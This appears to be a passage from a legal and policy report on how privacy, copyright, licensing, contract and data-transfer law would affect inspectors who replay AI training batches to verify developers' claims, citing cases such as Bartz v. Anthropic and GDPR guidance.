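The GDPR requires controllers to tell people which recipients, or at least which categories of recipient, will get their personal data. Under Article 4(9), public authorities that receive data "in the framework of a particular inquiry" under EU or national law do not count as recipients. If an EU authority opens an investigation into one developer's training run, the developer need not have listed that authority in its privacy notice.

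The exception is narrow. An authority that routinely collected samples from every developer each month would struggle to describe this as a particular inquiry. The preamble's examples, which are tax and customs authorities, financial investigators and market regulators, are all public bodies, so a private auditor does not qualify even if a regulator recommended it. A foreign authority acting only under its own country's law does not qualify either. The exception concerns only the list of recipients, and the authority must still follow data protection law. According to the preamble, controllers should also inform people about new purposes for their data.

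In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice held that an organisation collecting data directly from people must tell them about potential recipients at the time of collection. This applies even if the data would be anonymous to the recipient, because the organisation owes the duty to the people it collects from. A developer that trained on customer conversations without mentioning auditors therefore cannot fix the omission by pseudonymising the conversations before a voluntary audit. Developers that expect audits could include auditors in their privacy notices now.

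Scraped text comes under a different article because the developer did not get it from the people concerned. That article has an exception where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, which seems to suit a dataset of billions of web pages. The EDPB warns that developers can rely on the exception only when they fully meet its conditions. A public notice describing the audit programme would be a sensible, inexpensive precaution.

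### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would have written into the law a test under which whether data are personal depends on who holds them. The EU's privacy regulators opposed this change in February 2026. According to LexisNexis' *EDPB and EDPS publish joint opinion opposing Digital Omnibus personal data changes*, they argued that it would significantly narrow the definition of personal data and go further than the Court of Justice had.

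The member states seem to have agreed with them. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a compromise text had deleted the test by May. On 21 October, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* adds that the position sets standards for pseudonymisation (replacing identifying details with codes) and aims to make AI training easier.

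The privacy group noyb objects that the changes would create huge loopholes for AI companies. The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, although the noyb article *AI* (2026) describes the member states as having "passed" the change. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's campaign website, *Data Privacy Ranking*. The present GDPR applies until the Council and the Parliament agree.

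Even if a law allowed developers to train on personal data as a legitimate interest, they might still have to justify giving the same data to an inspector. Such a law would help inspections indirectly by removing some doubts about whether the original collection was lawful.

The EDPB's work programme for 2024–2025 included guidelines on web scraping for generative AI. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB warned that scraping can significantly affect people because it is indiscriminate and involves so much data. Stricter guidance would make it harder to defend both training on scraped text and later disclosing that text to an inspector.

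### The contrast with the United States

US privacy law has generally allowed companies to process personal data unless a particular rule forbids it, so a developer does not need to find a legal basis before showing a batch to an auditor. Federal rules have mostly applied to particular sectors or groups, covering, for example, health records held by hospitals and insurers, or data that online services collect from young children. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises, so the wording of a chatbot's privacy policy is important.

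Several states have broader laws. California's Consumer Privacy Act gives people rights over their data, but it excludes much information that is lawfully public and does not prevent companies from complying with official investigations. A developer would therefore face fewer privacy obstacles to disclosing public web pages in California than in the EU. In both places, customer conversations would be harder to disclose than web pages, because they are not public and the developer has usually made promises about them.

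## Copyright law and copies made for inspection

Copyright law restricts copying, so an inspection could infringe even if nobody reads the data. The copyright owner can forbid the copying that a replay involves unless an exception applies. No court appears to have ruled on such copies, so their legal status has to be inferred.

### The copies a replay makes

Ordinary training already involves a great deal of copying. *Bartz v. Anthropic* is a lawsuit that book authors brought in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The court's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic copied each selected book into a training set, cleaned the copy, and converted it into tokens, which the training program then copied repeatedly. Anthropic admitted that it could not practically estimate the number of copies.

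A replay starts from the tokens, which are numbers that software can turn back into readable text. Sending an inspector tokens instead of text therefore probably makes no legal difference. The table lists the further copies an inspection needs.

| Copy | Who makes it | Closest EU exception | Likely US defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches stored after training | Developer | Text and data mining, but perhaps not for this long | Fair use, if the archive serves only inspection |
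| Batches sent to the inspector's machines | Developer and inspector | Official proceedings or public security | Fair use, or the federal government-use rule |
| Temporary copies in memory | Whoever runs the machines | Temporary copies | Fair use |
| Sample kept as evidence | Inspector | Official proceedings or public security | Fair use, especially if a legal case follows |

A checkpoint might be a copy too, because models can memorise parts of their training data. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it.

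Which country's copyright law applies generally depends on where the copying takes place. A replay in a Texas data centre would come under US law, but if the batches were sent to Brussels, EU law would apply as well.

### EU exceptions for official inspections

The European Union's *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001) gives authors control over temporary and permanent copies of all or part of a work. Article 5(1) exempts transient or incidental copies that are an essential part of a technological process, have no independent economic significance and serve only to enable a lawful use. Copies in a chip's memory may qualify, but a batch of training data saved on an inspector's disk would not, because the Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (2009) that deletion must be automatic and not depend on a person's decision.

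Article 5(3)(e) suits an official inspection better. It lets member states permit the use of works for public security, or to ensure the proper performance of administrative, parliamentary or judicial proceedings. A formal investigation of one developer is probably an administrative proceeding. Routine monthly sampling may not be, but a government that feared a model could help people build weapons might justify it on public security grounds.

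This exception is optional, so its scope varies between countries. Germany allows "individual copies" for proceedings before a court or public authority, a term that fits a few documents better than a segment containing hundreds of thousands.

A private auditor would have more difficulty. In *Painer* (2011), newspapers published photographs of a kidnapped girl that the police had used in their search for her. The Court of Justice held that the press could not invoke the public security exception on its own initiative, only in coordination with the authorities. An auditor hired by the developer would presumably face the same objection, but one appointed by a regulator might not.

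Uses under these exceptions must also not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner's interests. A sealed replay should pass this test, since nobody would use it as a substitute for buying a book. An inspector who kept a searchable library of novels might fail it. The law firm RPC's *Copyright Directive* says a Court of Justice ruling should limit attempts to expand the Article 5(3) exceptions on grounds of free expression or press freedom. An inspector's attempt to expand them on grounds of AI safety may be limited in the same way.

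Authors also control the communication of their works to the public, but this right is less of an obstacle. In *BY v CX* (2020), the Court of Justice held that emailing a work to a court as evidence was not communication to the public, because only a limited group of officials would receive it. The same reasoning should cover sending works to a small inspection team.

### Whether a replay counts as text and data mining

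The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) added two copyright exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 covers scientific research by universities, other qualifying research organisations and cultural institutions. Article 4 covers anyone, including companies, but copyright owners can opt out.

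There is a reasonable case that a replay is mining. The EU's AI Act links the training of general-purpose models to mining and requires their developers to respect opt-outs under Article 4. If training is mining, repeating the same calculation on the same text should be too. The definition does not require the information to be new, and the directive's preamble lists government services among the uses of mining. A Hamburg court also took a broad view of mining in 2024, ruling that the makers of the LAION-5B dataset were mining when they used software to compare images with their captions. An appeal court upheld the outcome in 2025.

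The counterargument is that mining aims to discover something from the text, whereas an inspector uses the text only to test whether the developer told the truth. The definition of mining is broad enough that the first view, that a replay counts as mining, seems more likely to prevail. Even then, a replay could easily fail the conditions in Article 4.

A news site might add a machine-readable opt-out after the developer copied its articles but before the inspection. The developer's original copy could still be lawful, but the inspector would be making a new copy after the owner had objected.

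Article 4 allows people to keep copies only for as long as mining requires, and a developer may no longer need them for mining once training ends. The developer could argue that a planned replay is further mining, but Article 3 makes this harder. It expressly allows research bodies to keep copies to verify their results. Article 4 has no similar wording, which suggests that legislators did not intend commercial developers to have the same right.

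Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* says the research rule exists because data must remain available for others to corroborate findings. Keeping batches for a replay serves a very similar purpose. The directive's preamble suggests that member states could appoint trusted bodies to store the copies securely. A law on AI inspections could adopt a similar arrangement, but a commercial developer cannot rely on the existing one. A university could use Article 3 to replay a model for a scientific study if it had lawful access to the data, but it is less clear that checking compliance for a regulator would count as research.

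### UK exceptions for public administration

The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 has several exceptions for official work. Under section 45, nothing done for parliamentary or judicial proceedings infringes copyright. The Act defines judicial proceedings to include those before anyone with authority to decide a person's legal rights or liabilities. A regulator deciding whether to fine a developer could plausibly meet that definition, but one only gathering information probably would not. Section 46 covers Royal Commissions and statutory inquiries.

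Section 48, which covers material communicated to the government in the course of public business, applies only if the copyright owner supplied the work or permitted someone else to supply it. This rules out most scraped text.

Section 50 offers the clearest solution. If an Act of Parliament specifically authorises something, doing it does not infringe copyright unless that Act provides otherwise. Parliament could therefore authorise replay in a single clause. A general power to demand information might not be specific enough.

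Section 29A permits academic inspectors to copy lawfully accessed works for computer analysis in non-commercial research. It does not allow anyone to pass those copies to someone else without the copyright owner's permission, so a developer could not use it to supply copies to an outside inspector.

### Fair use in the United States

US law has a flexible defence called fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work. They assess different uses separately, so an inspector could not simply rely on a ruling that the developer's training was fair.

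The purpose of an inspection favours fair use. When Congress wrote the current Copyright Act in 1976, a House committee listed reproduction in judicial or legislative proceedings as an example of fair use. In *Jartech v. Clancy* (1982), a federal appeals court accepted that city officials could photograph and record films at an adult cinema as evidence for closing it. In *Bond v. Blum* (2003), another appeals court allowed lawyers in a child custody case to submit a man's entire unpublished manuscript, because they wanted it for its facts, not its literary value.

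Copyright law does not exempt all copying for legal proceedings, however. In *Images Audio Visual Productions v. Perini* (2000), a construction company copied a photographer's pictures of a building site for use in an arbitration. The court rejected the company's fair use defense, partly because the photographer was in the business of selling such pictures. A company that sells data specifically for testing AI models could make a similar complaint about an inspector who copied the data without paying.

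The nature of the works would often count against the inspector, since novels and other creative works get stronger protection than factual ones. The amount copied might also count against the inspector, because a replay needs every example in full. But courts have accepted complete copying where the purpose required it. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), an appeals court allowed the plagiarism checker Turnitin to store students' whole essays for comparison with later ones. A replay is similar because a machine processes the entire text and people mainly see a result. Sampling fewer segments would strengthen the inspector's argument.

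The effect on the market should be small if the text stays in a sealed system, but that changes if copies circulate. According to the law firm Finnegan, the *Bartz* court approved Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought partly because there was no evidence that Anthropic had shown, shared or sold the scans outside the company. A developer that sends such scans to an outside auditor could not claim to have kept them within the company.

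Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that US courts had not settled by 5 November whether developers may train on copyrighted work. In September, a federal appeals court had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which used summaries of legal points from the Westlaw database to train a rival legal search engine. In the court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) stresses that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used its material for a very similar purpose. An inspector does not compete with the copyright owners or use their material for a similar purpose. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the same court had ruled in April that a website could probably republish building standards word for word because its purpose was to tell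 people what the law is. Exact copying can therefore be fair if the purpose is different enough.

A small, sealed replay by a regulator has a good chance of being fair use. The fair use argument is weaker for a private audit done for a fee, with copies on the auditor's own servers.

### Copies made for the US government

A federal inspection has a further protection. If the government infringes a copyright, 28 U.S.C. 1498(b) (*Patent and copyright cases*) allows the owner to sue only the United States, in the Court of Federal Claims, for money. The same applies if a company infringes while acting for the government with its "authorization or consent". The federal purchasing rule *27.201-1 General* confirms that the owner cannot get an injunction to stop the copying or sue the authorised contractor directly.

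An auditor hired by a federal agency would fit this rule well. A developer that copied batches because the agency ordered it to might also qualify, but one that copied them for a voluntary audit would not. The law firm Wiley's *Intellectual Property Lessons from the Government Contracting Industry May Take Center Stage* explains that courts typically find government consent when a company had to choose between infringing and breaking a law, regulation or contract. Its examples are patent cases, though, and a developer would still have to show that it made the copies for the government.

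The government could face a large bill if fair use failed. The minimum statutory damages for ordinary infringement are $750 per work, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) notes in *Bartz*. The settlement in that case covered 482,460 registered books. If a federal inspection copied that many, the minimum would be about $362 million:

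$$482{,}460 \times \$750 \approx \$362 \text{ million}$$

Section 1498 does not apply to claims that arise abroad, so it would not protect a US inspector who copied data in Europe. It also does not protect the developer against a claim about the original training.

### Pirated works and *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Both EU mining exceptions require lawful access, so they would not cover books the developer obtained from a pirate site. The exception for official proceedings has no such condition, and adding one would make little sense, because an authority investigating piracy has to handle pirated files.

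Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and bought and scanned millions of printed ones. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Alsup described pirating books that were available to buy as "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if a company immediately used them for training and then discarded them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) explains that the ruling did not rest on that statement, because Anthropic had kept the copies for other purposes too.

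PPC Land's *Court finds fair use in AI training but rejects piracy defense* quotes Alsup's ruling that keeping pirated copies in case they proved useful "was its own use". A developer that kept its training batches in an ordinary research archive and later called them inspection records would invite the same criticism. A locked archive with a fixed retention period and no access for researchers would be easier to defend, at least for works that the developer obtained lawfully.

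Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, and to destroy the pirated files. The court gave final approval in July 2026, but Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed. The authors gave up their claims over past copying for AI inputs, but not over model outputs or anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025. The settlement would therefore not cover a new copy of one of those books made for an inspector, which would need its own legal defence.

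Anthropic also stated that the training data of its commercially released models included no part of two of its pirated collections, LibGen and PiLiMi. A replay could help test such a statement, but only if the missing books would have made up a noticeable share of a segment.

### Inspection records as evidence

An inspection could give copyright owners the evidence they need to sue, because a report might identify the works in a batch and the sites they came from. US damages can reach $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and a developer that kept using a collection of pirated works after an inspector pointed it out would be particularly exposed to damages on that scale.

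*Bartz* shows how valuable this information is. Anthropic gave the authors' lawyers a spreadsheet of the data mixes it had trained on, then took it back in April 2025. Alsup noted that Anthropic had resisted putting on record which copies it trained on, and he held the gaps in the record against it. When approving the settlement, the court referred to pre-trial evidence-gathering "that uncovered the full scope of the misconduct alleged".

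A confidentiality agreement with an auditor would offer limited protection, because a US court can order either the developer or the auditor to produce the records. Courts can restrict who sees such material, as one did for the inspection of OpenAI's data in the *New York Times* case. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information from public requests, and the AI Act requires EU authorities to protect trade secrets, but neither rule makes a developer completely immune from court orders.

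Legislators could go further by writing an AI inspection law that excludes the inspector's report from copyright cases but leaves the developer's original records available to the court. The developer would be no worse off for cooperating, and copyright owners could still seek all the evidence they can seek now. US law already has similar protections. It bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, so that investigators can write frankly. Another statute lets banks show legally privileged documents to their regulators without losing the privilege against everyone else.

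Copyright owners may still object to the secrecy. Some *Bartz* filings remained sealed until 21 January 2026, less than three weeks before the deadline for leaving the settlement. Two authors complained that this left them too little time, but the court found that the public rulings gave them enough information.

The dispute over whether training on copyrighted works is lawful is also likely to affect how each side views inspections. The Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* argues that the training ruling ignored precedent and predicts that a higher court will reverse it. On that view, every replay repeats an infringement, although inspections could also help authors discover who used their books. Developers including OpenAI and Meta maintain that training on unlicensed works is lawful and necessary, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books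 to Train AI Models* (2025). They have good reason to fear what an inspection might reveal, but if they defend their training as fair use, they would find it awkward to argue that copyright forbids an inspector from repeating a small part of it.

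## Data licences and customer contracts

A developer that has satisfied privacy and copyright law may still have promised in a contract with a publisher, hospital or customer that nobody else will see the data. A copyright exception that lets an inspector copy the data often does not override that promise. If the developer shares the data anyway, it is usually the one in breach, because the inspector has not signed the contract. In some countries, an inspector who knowingly encouraged the breach could also be liable.

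Several widely used agreements are public. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Government Entity Membership Agreement* licenses collections of speech and text to US government bodies. PhysioNet (2026) licenses hospital records for research. X (2025) publishes a developer agreement that covers posts from its social network, and explains it in *Restricted use cases*. Many websites and open datasets use the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence (CC BY). The main documents for business customers' prompts and files are Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the services agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that a newer OpenAI agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, so some wording may have changed.

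| Terms | May an outside inspector see the data? | May the developer copy them to another site? | Is inspection a permitted use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic Data Consortium | No, except some consultants | No, only listed sites | No, only linguistic education or non-commercial research |
| PhysioNet | No | Only if nobody else gains access | No, only scientific research |
| X | Up to 50,000 full posts a day | Within the same limit, if the site belongs to someone else | Only if X has approved it |
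| CC BY | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Only agents and advisers who need to, unless the law requires more | Yes, with the same limits on access | Only to carry out the contract, unless the law requires more |
| OpenAI | Only contractors and agents who need to, unless the law requires more | Yes, with the same limits on access | Only if the law requires it |

### Who may use the data, and for what

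Research licences are poorly suited to independent inspection. For some collections, the Linguistic Data Consortium lets a member give access only to employees and to consultants "within its control", each of whom must first sign an agreement. An auditor under the developer's control could qualify but would not be independent.

Companies sign a separate agreement with the Linguistic Data Consortium. According to its *Licensing* page, they may develop commercial technology only with data they received as for-profit members, and the licence for a particular collection can override the general terms. A US agency could join for $2,400 a year and get its own copy of many collections. But it could use them only for linguistic education or non-commercial research, and checking a company's training run is probably neither. Kielipankki's *CLARIN RES end-user license +ID +PLAN +BY +NORED +ND +OTHER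 v2.2*, which covers a collection of historical American English, likewise allows copying only for the purpose agreed with the user.

PhysioNet forbids researchers to share access with anyone else, and this duty continues after the licence ends. The ban seems to apply even if only a machine handles the records, since PhysioNet told users in 2023 that sending the data to an outside service such as ChatGPT counted as sharing them. Other terms for human-subject data are less strict. For example, those for one Harvard University research dataset let recipients pass the data on under the same conditions if their ethics committee agrees.

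X's limits on sharing posts would slow an inspection. Suppose posts of 50 tokens each made up 1% of a segment of 490 million tokens. Each such segment would contain 98,000 posts, and 29 of them would contain about 2.8 million. At the limit of 50,000 posts a day, the developer would need 57 days to hand them over, and the inspector would first have to accept X's terms. The developer could instead send the posts' identification numbers, up to 1.5 million in 30 days, and the inspector could download the posts from X. But X would supply only the current versions of posts that users hadn't deleted, so the batches might not match their hashes.

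X's terms also forbid anyone to use its posts to train a large general-purpose model, except for its own model, Grok. *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune or train* (Vidonne, 2025) dates this ban to 4 June 2025. A developer that trained on the posts lawfully before then might still be unable to replay the run, because a replay is itself training. The terms apply to anyone who continues to use X's content, and they don't distinguish between training a new model and replaying an old run. The developer could still argue that the ban targets new models and that an inspector discards the replayed weights.

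Some platforms restrict who can receive their data. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024) reports that Reddit's policy bars companies that license its data from making posts available to law enforcement agencies. An AI regulator that can impose fines might well count as a law enforcement agency.

CC BY causes far fewer problems. It allows anyone to copy and share a work for any purpose, and its main condition, crediting the author, applies only when someone shares the work with the public. The non-commercial version should still cover a government inspector, but it might not cover a private auditor who charges a fee. Neither version gives permission on behalf of people whose personal details appear in the text. The licence has no effect if the person who applied it did not own the work, and audits have found many wrong licence labels.

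### When the law requires disclosure

Confidentiality clauses often allow disclosure that the law requires. Anthropic may disclose a business customer's content if a law, a court or an administrative order requires it, and OpenAI has a similar exception. If a statute lets a regulator demand training batches, an order from that regulator would satisfy both exceptions. A voluntary audit would not, even if the government encouraged it, because the developer could refuse.

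To use this exception, Anthropic must normally notify the customer promptly and cooperate with the customer's efforts to prevent or narrow the disclosure. If a segment contained the content of 1,000 business customers, each could try to have its own files left out, and if any one succeeded, an exact replay would be impossible.

PhysioNet's licence and the Linguistic Data Consortium's government agreement have no such exception. This may matter less than it seems, because courts do not normally let a private contract override a valid legal order. In *Tournier v National Provincial and Union Bank of England* (1924), the English Court of Appeal held that a bank's duty of confidentiality to its customers does not apply when the law compels disclosure. The main benefit of a written exception is that both sides know in advance what will happen.

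An order from another country is less likely to excuse a breach of contract. In *X AG v A Bank* (1983), the High Court in London stopped the London branch of an American bank from handing over customers' documents that a US grand jury had demanded. An order from a foreign AI inspector might similarly not excuse a developer's breach of a contract governed by English law.

Signing a treaty would not usually be enough either, because treaties generally impose duties on states, not companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that US courts can enforce a treaty commitment only if the treaty is meant to have that effect or Congress passes a law. The UK and Ireland require legislation, and Irish law governs Anthropic's contracts with business customers in most of Europe. In the Netherlands, by contrast, some treaty provisions can bind people directly once the government has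 published them.

Congress passed a law in 1998 to give international chemical weapons inspectors access to private US sites. Without a similar law for an AI treaty, a US developer's decision to admit a treaty inspector would probably count as voluntary under its contracts.

### What developers promise business customers

When a company uses a developer's business service, it normally remains the controller of the personal data in its prompts and files, and the developer acts as its processor. OpenAI must follow the customer's instructions under the data processing addendum to its business contracts (OpenAI, 2025), unless a law that applies to it requires otherwise. Those instructions consist of the contract and the settings the customer chooses. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) contains much the same rule.

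Neither addendum includes an instruction for the developer to show data to an AI inspector. A developer that did so for its own reasons would become a controller for that disclosure under the GDPR and need its own legal basis. Disclosure under a US order could comply with the contract but still breach the GDPR, under which only duties in EU or member state law count.

Both addenda give audit rights to the customer. Anthropic lets a customer appoint an outside auditor, normally no more than once a year, to check that Anthropic is complying with the addendum. A customer could appoint an AI inspector, who could then check how Anthropic handled that customer's data, but not how it trained its models.

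Anthropic's addendum also lists verifying the "quality, security, and integrity" of its services as a reason for processing data. This seems a weak basis for a voluntary training audit, though a developer might argue that such an audit is a form of verification. The phrase more naturally refers to the service the customer pays for than to how the model behind it was trained.

Business customers' content should be absent from most training runs. Anthropic promises not to train on it, and OpenAI promises not to use it to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. Under separate consumer terms, both companies may train on conversations, depending on the user's settings.

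Fine-tuning a model for a particular customer is an exception. OpenAI's terms for US government buyers, for example, allow OpenAI to train on an agency's content if the result is only for that agency. An inspector could not replay such a run without the agency's files. Inspectors would also need customers' prompts if they reran a data centre's everyday work to check that it was not secretly training a model. The developer may already have deleted many of these prompts under its contracts.

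A developer might decide to break a promise and accept the consequences. Anthropic's terms generally limit damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but the customer can also ask a court to block the disclosure. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has a similar limit, but it does not apply to wilful misconduct, which could include knowingly giving a customer's files to an inspector without permission.

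### A batch with mixed sources

The terms of most commercial data deals are secret. OpenAI and the publisher News Corp announced a deal in 2024, for example, but did not release the contract. Published terms are mostly standard forms that a company offers to everyone, and a large developer may have negotiated looser or stricter ones. The news licence in the following example is therefore invented.

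A batch might contain 4,000 documents: 3,590 web pages under CC BY, 400 licensed news articles and 10 clinical notes under PhysioNet's terms. The news licence lets the developer's contractors see the articles if they sign a confidentiality agreement, and it allows disclosure required by law. If the developer invites a private auditor to replay the batch on the auditor's own machines, the web pages cause no difficulty and the auditor can sign the agreement for the news articles. But the clinical notes, only 0.25% of the documents, rule out replaying the full batch because PhysioNet's terms don't let the developer give anyone else access to them.

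If each document counts equally, the gradient $g$ that they all share is

$$g = \frac{1}{4{,}000}\left(\sum_{\text{web}} g_j + \sum_{\text{news}} g_j + \sum_{\text{clinical}} g_j\right)$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient from document $j$. The developer could calculate the clinical part itself and give the auditor only that sum. But the auditor would have no way to check it, and a dishonest developer could use it to hide the effect of undeclared data. The sum might also reveal the notes. Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training images and text from gradients, especially when few examples contributed to them.

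The auditor also could not easily avoid the clinical notes. If only one document in 10,000 were a clinical note and the notes were randomly scattered, about two-thirds of batches would have none, but a segment of 100 batches would contain about 40 notes. Letting the developer choose segments without any would defeat the purpose of random selection.

If a regulator ordered the replay under a statute, the developer would notify the news publisher and wait for any objection. The order would probably also override PhysioNet's ban, but it would not cure an earlier breach. A company that trained a commercial model on the notes may already have committed one by going beyond scientific research.

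### Changing the contracts

A developer can ask each licensor and customer for permission to show their data to inspectors. This is practical for a model trained on a dozen licensed archives, but one refusal blocks every segment that contains that party's material. A licensor can also demand more money after training than before, because the developer can no longer remove the data from the model's history.

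A contract could treat a customer's silence as permission. Anthropic and OpenAI already do this when they hire another company to process customers' personal data. Customers have 15 days to object under Anthropic's addendum and 30 under OpenAI's. A similar rule for inspectors would save the developer from collecting thousands of signatures, though some customers would probably miss the notice.

If anyone can license the data, the inspector could get a separate copy. The developer would then supply only a list of the documents and their order, and the inspector would check the copy against the hashes. The licensor would still have to allow the data to be used for inspection, and the copy would have to be the same version the developer used. This would not work for an archive licensed to only one developer.

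New contracts could include an inspection clause. It would need to define who counts as an inspector, permit copying and replay only for inspection, and forbid the inspector to pass the data on. It would help with voluntary audits only if it expressly covered them. X similarly allows researchers who get its data under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, to disclose that data to the responsible regulator. Anthropic has also adapted its confidentiality terms for US agencies to let them release information it considers confidential if freedom of information law requires it, after giving notice.

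Licensors may charge more for such a clause, and some may be unable to agree to it. A hospital that promised patients it would use their records only for research could not permit wider use on their behalf. The developer would then have to leave those records out or train on them in a separate stage, so that inspectors could replay the other segments. Training on them separately could change how well the model learns, and a developer could cheat in the stage that nobody may inspect.

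Developers can easily change their standard terms, but this mainly helps with future data. Anthropic can update its commercial terms on 30 days' notice, but the changes do not apply retroactively. Legislators could make inspection clauses compulsory. The EU did this for banks and other financial firms with its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. These firms' contracts with technology suppliers for critical services must let regulators inspect the supplier. A similar rule for training data would spare developers from bargaining over the clause, although licensors could still raise their prices or decline to sell.

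## Export controls and limits on moving data abroad

Even if everyone with rights in a batch agrees to an inspection, a government may forbid the developer to send the data abroad or show it to a foreigner. Four bodies of rules matter most for inspections between the United States and China: the GDPR's chapter on international transfers, a US rule on bulk personal data, China's data laws, and US export controls. All four are in force, but none refers to replay, so we again have to infer how they would apply to it.

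### What counts as sending data abroad

Giving people abroad remote access to data can legally count as moving it out of the country, even if the files stay where they are. In May 2025, Ireland's privacy regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China had remote access to European users' data without adequate guarantees. TikTok said it would appeal.

The GDPR does not define a transfer, so the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) set out a test with three conditions, which Mondaq's *EDPB Publishes Final Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfer of Personal Data* lists. The GDPR must apply to the sender, the sender must disclose the data or otherwise make them available to another controller or processor, and that recipient must be in a non-EU country or be an international organisation. A transfer therefore occurs when an inspector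 in Beijing opens a batch stored in Frankfurt. If the inspector flies to Frankfurt instead, it is less clear whether a transfer occurs, because the recipient is arguably still the agency in Beijing.

Similarly, the filing guidance from China's internet regulator treats data stored in China as exported if a foreign organisation or person can search, retrieve or download them.

US export law also covers disclosures inside the United States. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national there is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover commercial technology, that is the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military technology, the disclosure is an export to every country where the person has ever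 been a citizen. Showing a document to an inspector who was born in China and is now Canadian would be an export to Canada under the EAR, but to both countries under the ITAR. US permanent residents are not foreign persons under either set of rules.

Access alone is not always an export under the EAR. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the EAR, said in 2016 that neither briefly seeing an item nor merely having potential access to it necessarily releases the technology in it. An inspector who learned only whether two sets of weights matched would probably not receive any controlled technology.

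### European transfer rules

The GDPR allows personal data to be sent outside the EU in three main cases: the European Commission has decided that the destination country protects data adequately, the sender has put safeguards in place, or an exception in Article 49 applies. The Commission has made no adequacy decision for China. Its 2023 decision for the United States covers only companies that sign up to a set of privacy principles, so it would not cover a US government inspector.

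The usual safeguard is a standard contract that gives individuals rights they can enforce against the recipient. A private auditor could sign one, but a foreign state probably would not, because it would have to accept the authority of European regulators and courts.

A foreign government cannot avoid these rules by issuing an order. Under Article 48, which the EDPB (2024) quotes in draft guidelines, such an order is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement between that country and the EU or a member state. The EDPB finalised its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) in June. According to the National Law Review's *EDPB Finalizes Guidelines on Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities*, the guidelines' main point is that member states cannot automatically recognise or enforce foreign decisions.

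Article 48 leaves other transfer routes open, so a developer could still comply with a foreign authority's request if it had both a legal basis for the disclosure and a valid route for the transfer.

Article 49 allows transfers for important reasons of public interest, but EU law or the law of a relevant member state must recognise that interest. China's or America's interest in checking AI training would not be enough. In guidance from 2018, the EDPB said an international agreement on reciprocal cooperation can help show such an interest. It also warned against using this exception for large, systematic transfers, so the exception might cover one investigation but probably not monthly sampling.

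Another exception covers a sender's compelling legitimate interests, but only for a one-off transfer concerning a limited number of people. A segment of about 490,000 documents would be hard to fit within this exception. The remaining possibility, explicit consent, is as impractical here as for domestic inspections.

### The US rule on bulk personal data

The US Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) restricts certain deals that would give China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela access to Americans' data. According to White & Case (2026), every part of the rule has applied since 6 October 2025.

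The rule covers sensitive data once an American party gives the same foreign party more than a threshold amount in total over 12 months.

| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as a person's proteins | More than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans used for recognition | More than 1,000 people |
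| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health | More than 10,000 people |
| Personal finances | More than 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | More than 100,000 people |

If a dataset combines several types, the lowest of their thresholds applies. Names linked only to other contact details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, do not count. The rule also excludes data lawfully available on open websites at the time of the transaction. Most scraped text should therefore fall outside the rule, although text from a page its owner has since taken down might not.

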